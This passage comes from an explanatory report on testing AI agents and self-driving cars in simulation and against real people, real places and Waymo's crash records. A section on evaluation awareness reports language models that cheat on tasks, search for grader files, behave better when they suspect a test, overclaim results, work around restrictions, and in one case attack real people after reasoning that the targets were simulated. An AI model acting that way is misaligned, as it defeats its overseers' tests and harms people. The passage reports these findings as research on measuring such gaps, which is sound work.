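A test with 1,000 requests would probably not produce the behaviour, but according to the forecast, somebody among a million users may well see it. Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts for requests about dangerous chemicals and for power-seeking actions. The forecasts covered up to 1,000 times as many requests as the original test. For requests for dangerous information, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. With that precision, a developer can judge whether to expect a problem on the first day or after a year. The forecasts assume that later requests come from the same source as the test requests. Users break this assumption when they share a successful trick, as players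 did with the attack on Go programs.

### The assumed behaviour of people

Every probability in these experiments depends on p(x), which is largely an assumption about people. If that assumption is wrong, more runs only make the wrong estimate more precise. Moss and colleagues stress that their estimate for the runway detector depends heavily on the assumed approach angles and distances. The researchers in the left-turn experiment had no data on how often drivers brake suddenly or signal misleadingly, so they picked round numbers such as one in 1,000 per time step.

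*A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) describes simulated pedestrians with human limits on perception, reaction and movement. They reproduce ten patterns observed in real people, including how pedestrians adjust while crossing. Under the same conditions, they had fewer collisions than CARLA's standard pedestrians, so a company that used the standard ones would estimate a higher crash rate for the same car.

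Engineers can fit p(x) to data. Lee and colleagues took their aircraft encounters from a statistical model built from radar recordings of the entire US airspace, and Feng and colleagues used recorded traffic. This works best for common behaviour, because the recordings contain few examples of the rare behaviour that causes most failures. People may also act differently around a driverless car than around the human drivers in the data.

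Importance sampling partly solves this problem, because a tester can recalculate the weights for a different p(x) without repeating any runs. In the example with careless pedestrians, if one person in 200 is careless instead of one in 1,000, the weight of each collision rises from 0.002 to 0.01 and the estimate rises from 0.00002 to 0.0001. Testers can report a range of failure probabilities for a range of plausible assumptions, which is less misleading than a single figure with a narrow margin of error. The range still doesn't account for behaviour that the simulated people never show.

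Comparing two systems under the same assumptions can also reduce the problem, since errors that affect both equally cancel out. But some errors may affect one system more than the other. If one driver fails when pedestrians run and another fails when they hesitate, the ranking depends on which pedestrian behaviour is more common.

Falsification avoids most of this difficulty. Engineers can learn about a specific weakness from a simulated collision, however improbable, provided that the weakness also exists in reality. The conflicting messages to three aircraft were worth fixing even though nobody knew exactly how often they would arise. An estimated failure probability is a weaker basis for approving an agent, unless the tester also shows how the estimate changes with the assumptions about people.

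## Comparisons of simulated tests with real people and real places

Researchers run matching tests in simulation and in the real world to find out whether simulated failures and passes carry over. This can be slow. On one test track, about eight people spent half a day setting up a single scenario and another half a day on about 25 runs. Tests of conversations are easier to repeat with real people.

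### Real customers for a simulated shop

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues replaced the simulated customers of τ-bench with people. They recruited 451 adults online, who each read the instructions for one of the 165 shop and airline tasks and played the customer. Three separate groups covered the tasks, so the team could measure how much the groups differed. Then 31 language models played the same customers. The agent (GPT-5.2) and the automatic scoring stayed the same throughout.

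To summarise the comparison, the team devised the User-Sim Index, the average of six scores from 0 to 100. The table shows these scores for DeepSeek-V3.1, the simulator with the highest index. The column for people compares one group of participants with another, so it indicates the highest scores a simulator could reasonably achieve.

| Score | What it compares | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
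| Communication style | Politeness, length of messages and similar features | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Information pattern | How much the customer reveals in each message | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Clarification | Questions and expressions of doubt or certainty | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reaction to errors | Emotion, accusations and changes of approach | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Outcomes | How often the agent succeeds | 91.9 | 88.1 |
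| Ratings | Answers to a survey about the conversation | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| **User-Sim Index** | Average of the six | **92.7** | **76.0** |

The four behaviour scores come from counts of words and patterns. If a feature occurs at rate M in the simulator's messages and at rate H in people's, then

score for the feature = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

The score is 100 when the simulated customer and people have equal rates. With GPT-4o as the customer, 49.0% of messages were polite, compared with 15.3% for people, which gives a score of 48. Only 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% for people, which gives a score of 7. The formula ignores the direction of the difference, so a simulated customer that is polite half as often as people gets the same score as one that is polite twice as often.

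For the outcome score, the team sorted the tasks into five difficulty levels. At each level, they took the absolute difference between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people. They averaged these differences, weighted by the number of tasks, and subtracted the result from 100. For the ratings, people and models judged the same conversations on points such as efficiency and whether they would use the agent again.

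Communication style and ratings account for about two thirds of the gap between DeepSeek-V3.1 and people, and outcomes contribute the least. The index therefore depends more on how lifelike a simulated customer is than on whether it produces the right success rate. GPT-4o, for example, scored only 31.5 for style but 90.4 for outcomes, which was close to the score for people. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting the components separately.

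More capable models were reliably better at imitating customers only within the GPT series. Four models that other researchers trained to imitate users or sound human scored between 46.9 and 67.2, below most of the general-purpose models.

### Customers who are too easy to serve

Simulated customers tend to give all their details at once. One might open with a full name, email address, order number and order date, while a real customer writes that she needs help with a return under "Sarah". UserLM-8B, one of the specially trained models, included 4.8 identifiers such as order numbers per message, compared with 2.6 for people. When the first message contains every detail, the simulation doesn't test whether the agent would notice a missing one.

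Simulated users are also patient. Real people accused the agent of being ridiculous and demanded that it waive fees, while the simulators more often suggested another way forward, such as by offering their email address instead. GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1% of messages, compared with 8.4% for people. These counts include messages sent before the agent made any mistake, so they reflect general manner more than reaction to errors.

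The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people as customers. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the simulators' cooperative habits, which is plausible, though the comparison does not isolate which habit matters most. The agent succeeded less often with the four specially trained models than with people, apparently because those models followed instructions poorly. UserLM-8B sometimes opened a conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

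All these success rates come from the automatic check of the shop's or airline's database, and the participants often disagreed with it. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed it to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Both the check and the participants can be wrong, because the check can reject a valid solution that its designers did not expect, and a customer cannot see whether the agent made the correct change in the database.

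A language model's ratings of an agent also cannot replace the customer's. GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale and its overall quality by 18%. It was slightly too strict in judging whether the agent had completed the task.

### The direction of the error

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) also tested τ-bench with people, using GPT-4o as the agent, but they asked which people and which tasks the simulation gets wrong. They first ran all 115 shop tasks three times with each of four models as the customer.

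| Model playing the customer | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |

Changing only the model that simulated the customer changed the agent's score by almost nine percentage points. A developer who switched the simulated customer from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 between two releases could mistake the difference for an improvement in the agent. Part of the difference may arise because newer models have seen the benchmark's tasks in their training data.

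For the comparison with people, the team ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They then picked 18 tasks, three for each possible number of successful runs from zero to five. They recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in most groups, and each person completed four of the 18 tasks.

Americans succeeded 45.2% of the time on average across the six levels of difficulty. The simulated average was 50%, because the team had chosen equal numbers of tasks with simulated success rates of 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. The averages differed by only about five points because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. People succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks that never succeeded with the simulated customer, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks that succeeded 60% of the time in simulation. The average absolute error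 was 15.1 points.

Some of the error on the hardest tasks probably comes from the way the team chose them. If the agent fails a task in all five simulated runs, its success rate with real people can only be the same or higher. Five runs are also too few to measure the rate precisely. Even if the agent succeeded 31% of the time with simulated customers too, it would fail all five runs 16% of the time. Zhou and colleagues reduce this problem by rating each task's difficulty from the average over all their simulators. This kind of chance error does not easily explain the result at the 60% level, where the simulated rate could have been too low or too high. But each level contains only three tasks, so a different set of 18 tasks could show a different pattern.

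The error also depends on who the customer is. The table shows the agent's success rate with each group of customers and the simulation's average error, again ignoring the sign.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
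| US, African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18 to 34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18 to 34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18 to 34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The difference between the two American dialects remained statistically significant after the team accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The differences between countries were not significant. The single success rate from a simulated customer cannot be accurate for both a group at 52% and a group at 33%.

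The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people to decide who had caused each failure.

| Cause of the failure | Simulated customers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Other | 8.9% | 2.2% |

Engineers who worked only from the simulated failures would spend much of their time on the agent's own mistakes and less on helping it handle customers who are vague or misunderstand questions. However, the participants were acting out someone else's wishes from written instructions. A participant might overlook one of three requests and cause a failure, but someone who really wants to return a water bottle is unlikely to forget it. Both studies may therefore exaggerate how often real customers cause failures and how much lower the agent's success rate would be with them than with simulated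 customers.

### What the two studies have in common

Both teams found that simulated customers were much more polite than people. Seshadri and colleagues found polite phrases in 39.2% of the simulated customers' messages, compared with 19.9% of people's. Both teams also found that simulation overstates success on a large part of the benchmark.

The two studies seem to disagree about the hardest tasks, where only Seshadri and colleagues found that simulation understates success. The mix of tasks may explain this. Seshadri and colleagues used as many tasks with a 0% success rate as with a 100% success rate, whereas the full set of shop tasks is easier, with an average success rate of 67.8% for the same pair of models. When they looked at participants from different countries, simulation consistently overstated success on the easiest tasks. In a benchmark with many easy tasks and few very hard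 ones, these overstatements would outweigh the understatements and produce the general inflation that Zhou and colleagues report.

The studies also differ on whether better instructions help. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people they had observed and ran it on 50 tasks. Some of its habits became more human, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and its average outcome error rose from 18 to 29 points. Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated customer to be less polite, which reduced the error for groups it had represented badly. Both experiments were small, and testers using either method would still need to check the results against real people.

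Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers compare agents broadly with simulators, then have people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers each domain and includes easy and hard ones. Developers would report whether the agents still rank in the same order. This is a sensible use of money, since a ranking can be right even when every success rate is too high. But each study had people talk to only one agent, so neither shows how often the rankings from simulators and people match.

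### Simulated failures on a test track

For a self-driving car, the equivalent of recruiting customers is staging the simulated scenario with a real vehicle. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) did this in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* at GoMentum Station, a test site in California. They scanned part of the site with lidar and cameras and built a copy of it in a driving simulator, including bumps and cracks in the road. They tested Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving program from January 2019, so the results are weak evidence of how well today's cars drive. The results are still useful for measuring how well simulated results carry over to real vehicles.

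In the scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, stops in the road for a moment and then goes on. Three settings vary: when the pedestrian sets off (7 to 15 seconds after the car), how far they walk before hesitating (4 to 7 m) and how long they hesitate (1 to 3 seconds). The specification requires

always (distance between the centres of car and pedestrian > 2.5 m)

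The front bumper is 2.1 m from the car's centre, so a violation in front of the car means a collision or a very near miss. A violation at the side leaves more room, because the side is only 0.95 m from the centre.

The search program ran 1,294 simulated tests, and 2% of them violated the specification. The team chose seven tests to repeat on the track and ran each one two to five times. Somebody started a pulley by hand when a countdown ended, and it pulled a dummy across the road.

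| Result in simulation | Tests | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Passed, with settings close to those of failed tests | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Passed, with settings far from those of failed tests | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Simulated failures therefore recurred in 5 of 8 real runs (62.5%), and simulated passes in 14 of 15 (93.3%). With so few runs, the 95% intervals would be wide even if the runs were independent, at roughly 25% to 91% for failures and 68% to almost 100% for passes. Repeats of the same test are not fully independent, so the real uncertainty is greater.

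The simulator was clearly useful for choosing what to test on the track, since a run based on a simulated failure was about nine times as likely to be unsafe as one based on a simulated pass. It was less useful for declaring the car safe. If these rates held for 1,000 random tests, the 20 that failed in simulation would produce about 12 unsafe runs on the track, and the 980 that passed would produce about 65. The figure of 65 is too high, because two thirds of the track runs based on simulated passes had settings close to those of failed tests. But even if only 1% of the passes were unsafe on the track, the simulator would have passed nearly half of the unsafe tests.

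Even when a test fails both in simulation and with a real car, the faults may differ. In one test that had failed in simulation, the real car hit the dummy on the first run because its software did not detect the dummy for at least a second. On the second run, the software detected the dummy but kept switching between yielding and going first. Such switching caused four of the six unsafe runs. In another unsafe run, the software wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. Repairing only one of these faults would leave the car unsafe.

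The distances also varied a great deal. One test had a closest approach of 4.8 m in simulation and between 3.4 and 14.4 m in five runs on the track. Another passed in simulation with a closest approach of 5.9 m between the two centres, but that distance fell to 1.9 m on the first real run.

To find out how much of this came from the simulator, Fremont and colleagues simulated four track runs again, five times each, using the actual timings from the track. They compared the car's paths using the Skorokhod metric, which measures the worst deviation between two timed paths. If two paths differ by 1 m at one point, or if one runs a second later than the other, the distance is 1.

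| Track run | Real path compared with simulated paths | Simulated paths compared with each other |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 2.8 |
| 3 (the collision) | 10.9 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 3.3 |

Repeated runs in the simulator differed from each other, but less than they differed from the real tests. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator did not properly model a slight slope. Other likely causes are errors in the car's GPS position, fewer lidar points in simulation and different computers running the driving software. The researchers concluded that their simulator could produce similar behaviour but was not accurate enough to guarantee anything about the real car.

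*A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) points out that a search may generate situations that never happen in traffic. Testers can still reproduce such a situation perfectly on a track, because they control the dummy. A failure there proves that the weakness is real, but only traffic records can show whether anybody will encounter it.

Engineers can sometimes check a simulated failure without a test track. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that searches real recordings with labelled vehicles and people for those that match a simulated scenario. If the car's software also fails on those recordings, the failure is not just an artefact of synthetic images. This is much cheaper than staging the scene, but it suits perception faults better than closed-loop faults, because a recording cannot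 change when the car brakes.

### Using cheap tests to choose expensive ones

Fremont and colleagues ran their simulations before their track tests. In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), from MIT and the chipmaker NVIDIA, alternate between a proxy system, which is easier to test, and a target system, which is harder to test. Each batch of tests on the target improves the choice of the next.

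The method begins with a few random tests on the target and fits a model that predicts how badly the target will fail in any situation. It then looks for situations unlike those already tested, runs them on the proxy, and combines the results with the model's predictions to estimate the risk on the target. From the situations with a high estimated risk, it picks a varied batch to run on the target. It updates the model with the results and repeats the cycle until it reaches the limit on target tests.

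To combine the information, the method takes a group of similar situations. In n of them it has both a prediction for the target and a result from the proxy, and in k others only a result from the proxy. The estimated risk is

average prediction for the target + β × (average proxy result in the k others − average proxy result in the n)

where

β = k / (n + k) × (covariance of prediction and proxy result) / (variance of proxy result)

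Suppose n = 10 and k = 40, and the covariance divided by the variance is 0.5, so that β = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The average prediction for the target is 0.30. The proxy's average is 0.50 in the ten situations and 0.60 in the other 40, which suggests that the ten were slightly easier than usual. The estimate becomes 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.34. If the proxy's results were unrelated to the target's, the covariance and β would be close to zero, and the proxy would barely change the estimate.

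The team tried this on four pairs of systems, though only two of the targets were real.

| Task | Proxy | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a car's path | Open-loop replay of recorded traffic | Closed-loop simulation |
| Grasping and lifting objects with a robot arm | A photorealistic simulator | The same simulator with a different appearance |
| Detecting vehicles in street scenes | Synthetic copies of the scenes | Real recordings |
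| Walking at a commanded speed on four legs | Physics simulator | A real robot |

The method found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other search methods did with the same number of expensive tests. With the walking robot, Parashar and colleagues were limited to 30 real tests. About 60% of the tests their method selected ended in failure, compared with about 50% for a competing method. About 20% of their method's tests ended in the most severe kind of failure, which the competing method never found. These percentages are rough because the team repeated the experiment only twice.

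The proxy helps more when it correlates more strongly with the target. In the vehicle-detection task, the correlation was about 0.5, and using the proxy raised the share of selected tests that ended in failure from 17% to 24%. In the dangerous situations of the path-planning task, the correlation was about 0.15, and the proxy helped little. A developer can tell from β after a few paired tests how useful the simulator is. Like other searches for failures, the method does not estimate the probability of failure.

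### Agents that recognise a test

A car's software drives differently in simulation only if the images or the physics differ from those of a real street. A language model, however, may infer from the situation itself that it is being tested, for example because a customer's story is too neat or a password is too easy to find in an open file. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) defines evaluation awareness as the ability of an AI system to recognise when it is being tested. A model's output may include an explicit suspicion of being tested, or researchers may find signs of it only in the model's internal activity.

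Measured rates of evaluation awareness have risen quickly. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports rates of 1% to 2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained by reinforcement learning. Some of those models searched for files with names like "grader.py" during the test. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports signs from pre-release tests that AI systems are losing several properties that let people monitor them.

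These figures don't form a single trend because they measure different things. A model can distinguish a test from real work without thinking about it, and it can consider the possibility of a test without believing it. Anthropic uses a stricter measure. An investigator with access to the model's internal activity reviews each audit transcript, and a judge model scores from 1 to 10 how strongly awareness of a test is connected to what the model does. By this measure, awareness influenced a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, according to Anthropic's report as quoted by cheema.

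### How recognition changes behaviour

Frequent suspicion does not by itself make a test misleading. Suppose a model misbehaves at rate a when it suspects a test and at rate b when it does not. It suspects a test in a share s of test runs and in a share r of real tasks. Then

rate in tests − rate in service = (s − r) × (a − b)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 7% of the tasks it suspects are tests and in 34% of the tasks it doesn't. If it suspects 80% of tests and 5% of real tasks, it misbehaves in 12.4% of tests but in 32.7% of real tasks. If it misbehaved equally often whether or not it suspected a test, the rate in tests would match the rate in real tasks, even if it suspected every test. cheema calls this property evaluation invariance and criticises Anthropic for publishing how often its model is aware of a test but not how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes its behaviour.

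*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an informal experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the experimenter added a line describing the environment as "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The experiment took a couple of days and covered one task. The model may already have suspected a test in some of the runs without the line, so the full effect could be larger.

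Fable 5.2 also cheated in only about 10% of runs across a set of such traps, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But it did cheat on an ordinary programming task that happened to have an exploitable scoring system, and peralice judged that it overclaims and exploits weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5 does. A tester who relied on the traps alone would have considered Fable 5.2 much more honest than Opus 5.5.

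A larger comparison by OpenAI suggests the opposite. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models they compared did worse in tests than on comparable decisions in real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for. For example, an agent that thinks it has to prove its persistence might work around a restriction that it would respect in ordinary work.

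Some of this gap could come from differences between the test and real situations, since no two sets of decisions are exactly comparable. The researchers therefore varied what they told the models. Telling a model only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose substantially changed its success rate, and telling it a false purpose changed the rate in the opposite direction. This may also explain peralice's result, because the added line states what the benchmark measures as well as that there is one.

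In the earlier work that Hobbhahn describes, suppressing models' awareness of a test made covert harmful behaviour more common, and adding awareness made it less common. A test can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is, and no general correction will work because the direction depends on the model and how it interprets the test. Hsu and Arnesen report that OpenAI has started to track the gap between tests and real use directly. OpenAI's current approach, described in *How we measure alignment* (2026), combines fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits.

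A model can also mistake reality for a test. During a cybersecurity evaluation by AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that the attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

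Testers counting failures in a driving simulator can discard a crash caused by a gap in the road map. But Järviniemi and colleagues advise against discarding a language model's misconduct when its reasoning includes the claim that nothing was real, because the stated belief may be an excuse that the model would also use outside the test.

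## Records and investigations of agents in service

Driverless taxis have better public records than most learned agents in service. US companies must report the taxis' crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. Waymo also publishes its mileage, so researchers can calculate how often its cars crash.

### Crash rates

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares their crash rates with the company's estimates for human drivers on surface streets in the same areas. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them.

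| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row represents about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically meaningful comparison. The 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be enough only if nobody had died.

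The reduction varies by crash type. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers, and seven with pedestrians, compared with an expected 93. The reduction was much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 compared with an expected 169, and these make up nearly half of the injury crashes involving Waymo's cars.

The method comes from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's researchers. One of these, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), compared crashes by type over 56.7 million miles. An obvious objection is that the company was assessing itself. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* reports the reply that outsiders could use the same public data, but that no one else has taken up the work.

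*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a July 2026 study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), examined crash reports that Waymo and other companies had filed from 2021 to 2024. Of the 736 crashes on public roads with the automation switched on, only 22% met its test of being crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars without a driver, over about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often.

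IIHS found that Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower than the human rate, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. For all police-reportable crashes, IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data. Waymo could truthfully say its cars had 68%, 82% or 95% fewer crashes, depending on which crashes it counted.

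### Which human drivers to compare with

The human figures need several adjustments. About a third of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Uncorrected, the rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't make this correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse on those measures than they are.

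Crash rates also depend on whether one counts crashes or crashed vehicles. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each vehicle has crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless car that also crashes once in 100 miles has done as well as they have, but it would look twice as dangerous if its rate were compared with the human figure of one crash per 200 miles. Across the United States, there are 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, and Waymo uses the crashed-vehicle rate.

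Location makes an even larger difference. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. A car with two such crashes per million miles would look 70% safer than human drivers in San Francisco but slightly less safe than those in Phoenix. Waymo therefore weights the human rate by where its cars drive within each city. It does not adjust for time of day, although human crash rates are generally higher late at night.

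A more basic objection is that the average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. In some other research, Waymo uses a stricter standard, a hypothetical driver who is unimpaired and always watching the road. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* describes Koopman's still stricter standard, a "careful and competent" driver who adapts to the surroundings.

The two standards can lead to different verdicts on the same crash. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. An attentive driver might have reacted no faster than the car did, but a careful one might already have been driving more slowly because it was drop-off time and other children and a crossing guard were nearby. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) describes an investigation into whether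 the car was driving carefully enough for those conditions.

Driverless cars also have an advantage in injury statistics that is unrelated to how well they drive, because many have nobody inside to be hurt. Jang (2026) found in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that 52% of the driverless cars in reported crashes had no passengers. In a set of more serious crashes, somebody was hurt in 28% of those involving a driverless car and 66% of those involving human-driven vehicles. The driverless figure rises to 44% when only cars with passengers are counted, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that deploy airbags have fallen about as much as injury crashes. This is a good argument that empty cars explain only part of the reduction in injury crashes.

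### Why a good average can hide a new error

In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's cars began driving past stopped school buses. The company identified 12 citations for this over about seven weeks, during which its fleet drove roughly 14 million miles, or about one citation per 1.2 million miles. None of these incidents caused a collision, so they did not affect its crash rate. Even if one had seriously injured a child, Waymo would have had four serious crashes instead of three, and its serious crash rate would still have been 93% below the human rate.

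The average also combines all versions of the software. The faulty version was in wide use for about two months, and the miles driven in that period were roughly 7% of Waymo's total by June 2026, so it has little effect on the average.

A software error can affect a whole fleet at once. A driver who misunderstands the rules on school buses endangers children along one commute, but a single software release gave the same fault to more than 3,000 Waymo cars. Waymo's cars also keep running into unexpected situations as the company enters more cities, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

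### The school buses

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a school bus from a side street. The bus was letting children off, with its red lights flashing, its stop arm out and a second arm extended at the front. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, passing near the children, and continued along its other side. Nobody was in the car to supervise it. The regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation on 17 October after a media report (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, NHTSA, 2025). Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA considered it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

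Waymo explained the problem on 10 December in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had long had features that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses, and these features had not previously caused the problem. Then a software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions.

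With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The older features then made the car drive on to clear the way while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. This was a feature interaction, since making way for a bus and trying to improve predictions are each sensible on their own.

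Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October, after noticing that the company's cars were passing stopped school buses more often. On 30 October, Waymo decided not to wait for the next regular release, and updated all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. After the update, getting out of the way no longer took priority over standing still for a school bus. The recall covered 3,067 driving systems, all in cars that Waymo owned and had already updated.

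The Austin school district had documented 19 incidents and asked Waymo to stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off times. On 24 November, NHTSA asked Waymo whether it would do so (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo refused to suspend the service and said its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

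### A wrong answer from a remote worker

Another Waymo car passed a school bus that was loading students in Austin on 12 January 2026, eight weeks after the company had finished the update. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, published a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), in March.

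A school bus stopped to pick up children just before 8 a.m. on a road with two lanes in each direction. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three human drivers then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote worker in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth driver passed, the worker answered "No". The car drove on while the stop arms were still out and another car followed it, but there was no crash.

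The update could not have prevented this in the way it was meant to prevent the earlier incidents, because the car had stopped correctly and was waiting for advice when the human fallback failed. A simulated test in which the remote worker always gives the right answer would miss this failure. Testers would need to include wrong, late and missing answers, at rates measured from real remote workers. They could also test whether the car should accept a "No" when its own cameras show flashing red lights.

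### Open questions about the fix

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall solved the problem. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA identified in its first investigation had happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished the update. Schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

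Waymo replies that it has received no citation involving a school bus since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is encouraging, but a car can pass a bus without getting a citation. The first incident that Waymo linked to the August release led to no citation, and the company found it only through its own monitoring.

The regulator's figure is also less damning than it sounds. Suppose the faulty software was in wide use for nine school weeks and 36 school weeks have passed since the fix. If the fix had made no difference, 80% of the incidents would have happened after it. If only 60 out of 100 did, the rate fell from 4.4 incidents a week to 1.7. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that the total is not public, so only Waymo and NHTSA can do this calculation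 with the real numbers. Even a large fall in the rate would not explain the incidents that remained.

| Incidents | Established | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | By Waymo's account, new predictions triggered older features that made the car clear the way | Why Waymo did not catch this before the release |
| 12 January 2026 | The car stopped and asked, and a remote worker wrongly answered "No" | Why the worker gave that answer, and what the NTSB will determine as the probable cause |
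| Others after the fix | Most of the incidents that NHTSA identified belong to this group | Whether the old fault persisted or other faults caused them |

### What the files reveal about simulation

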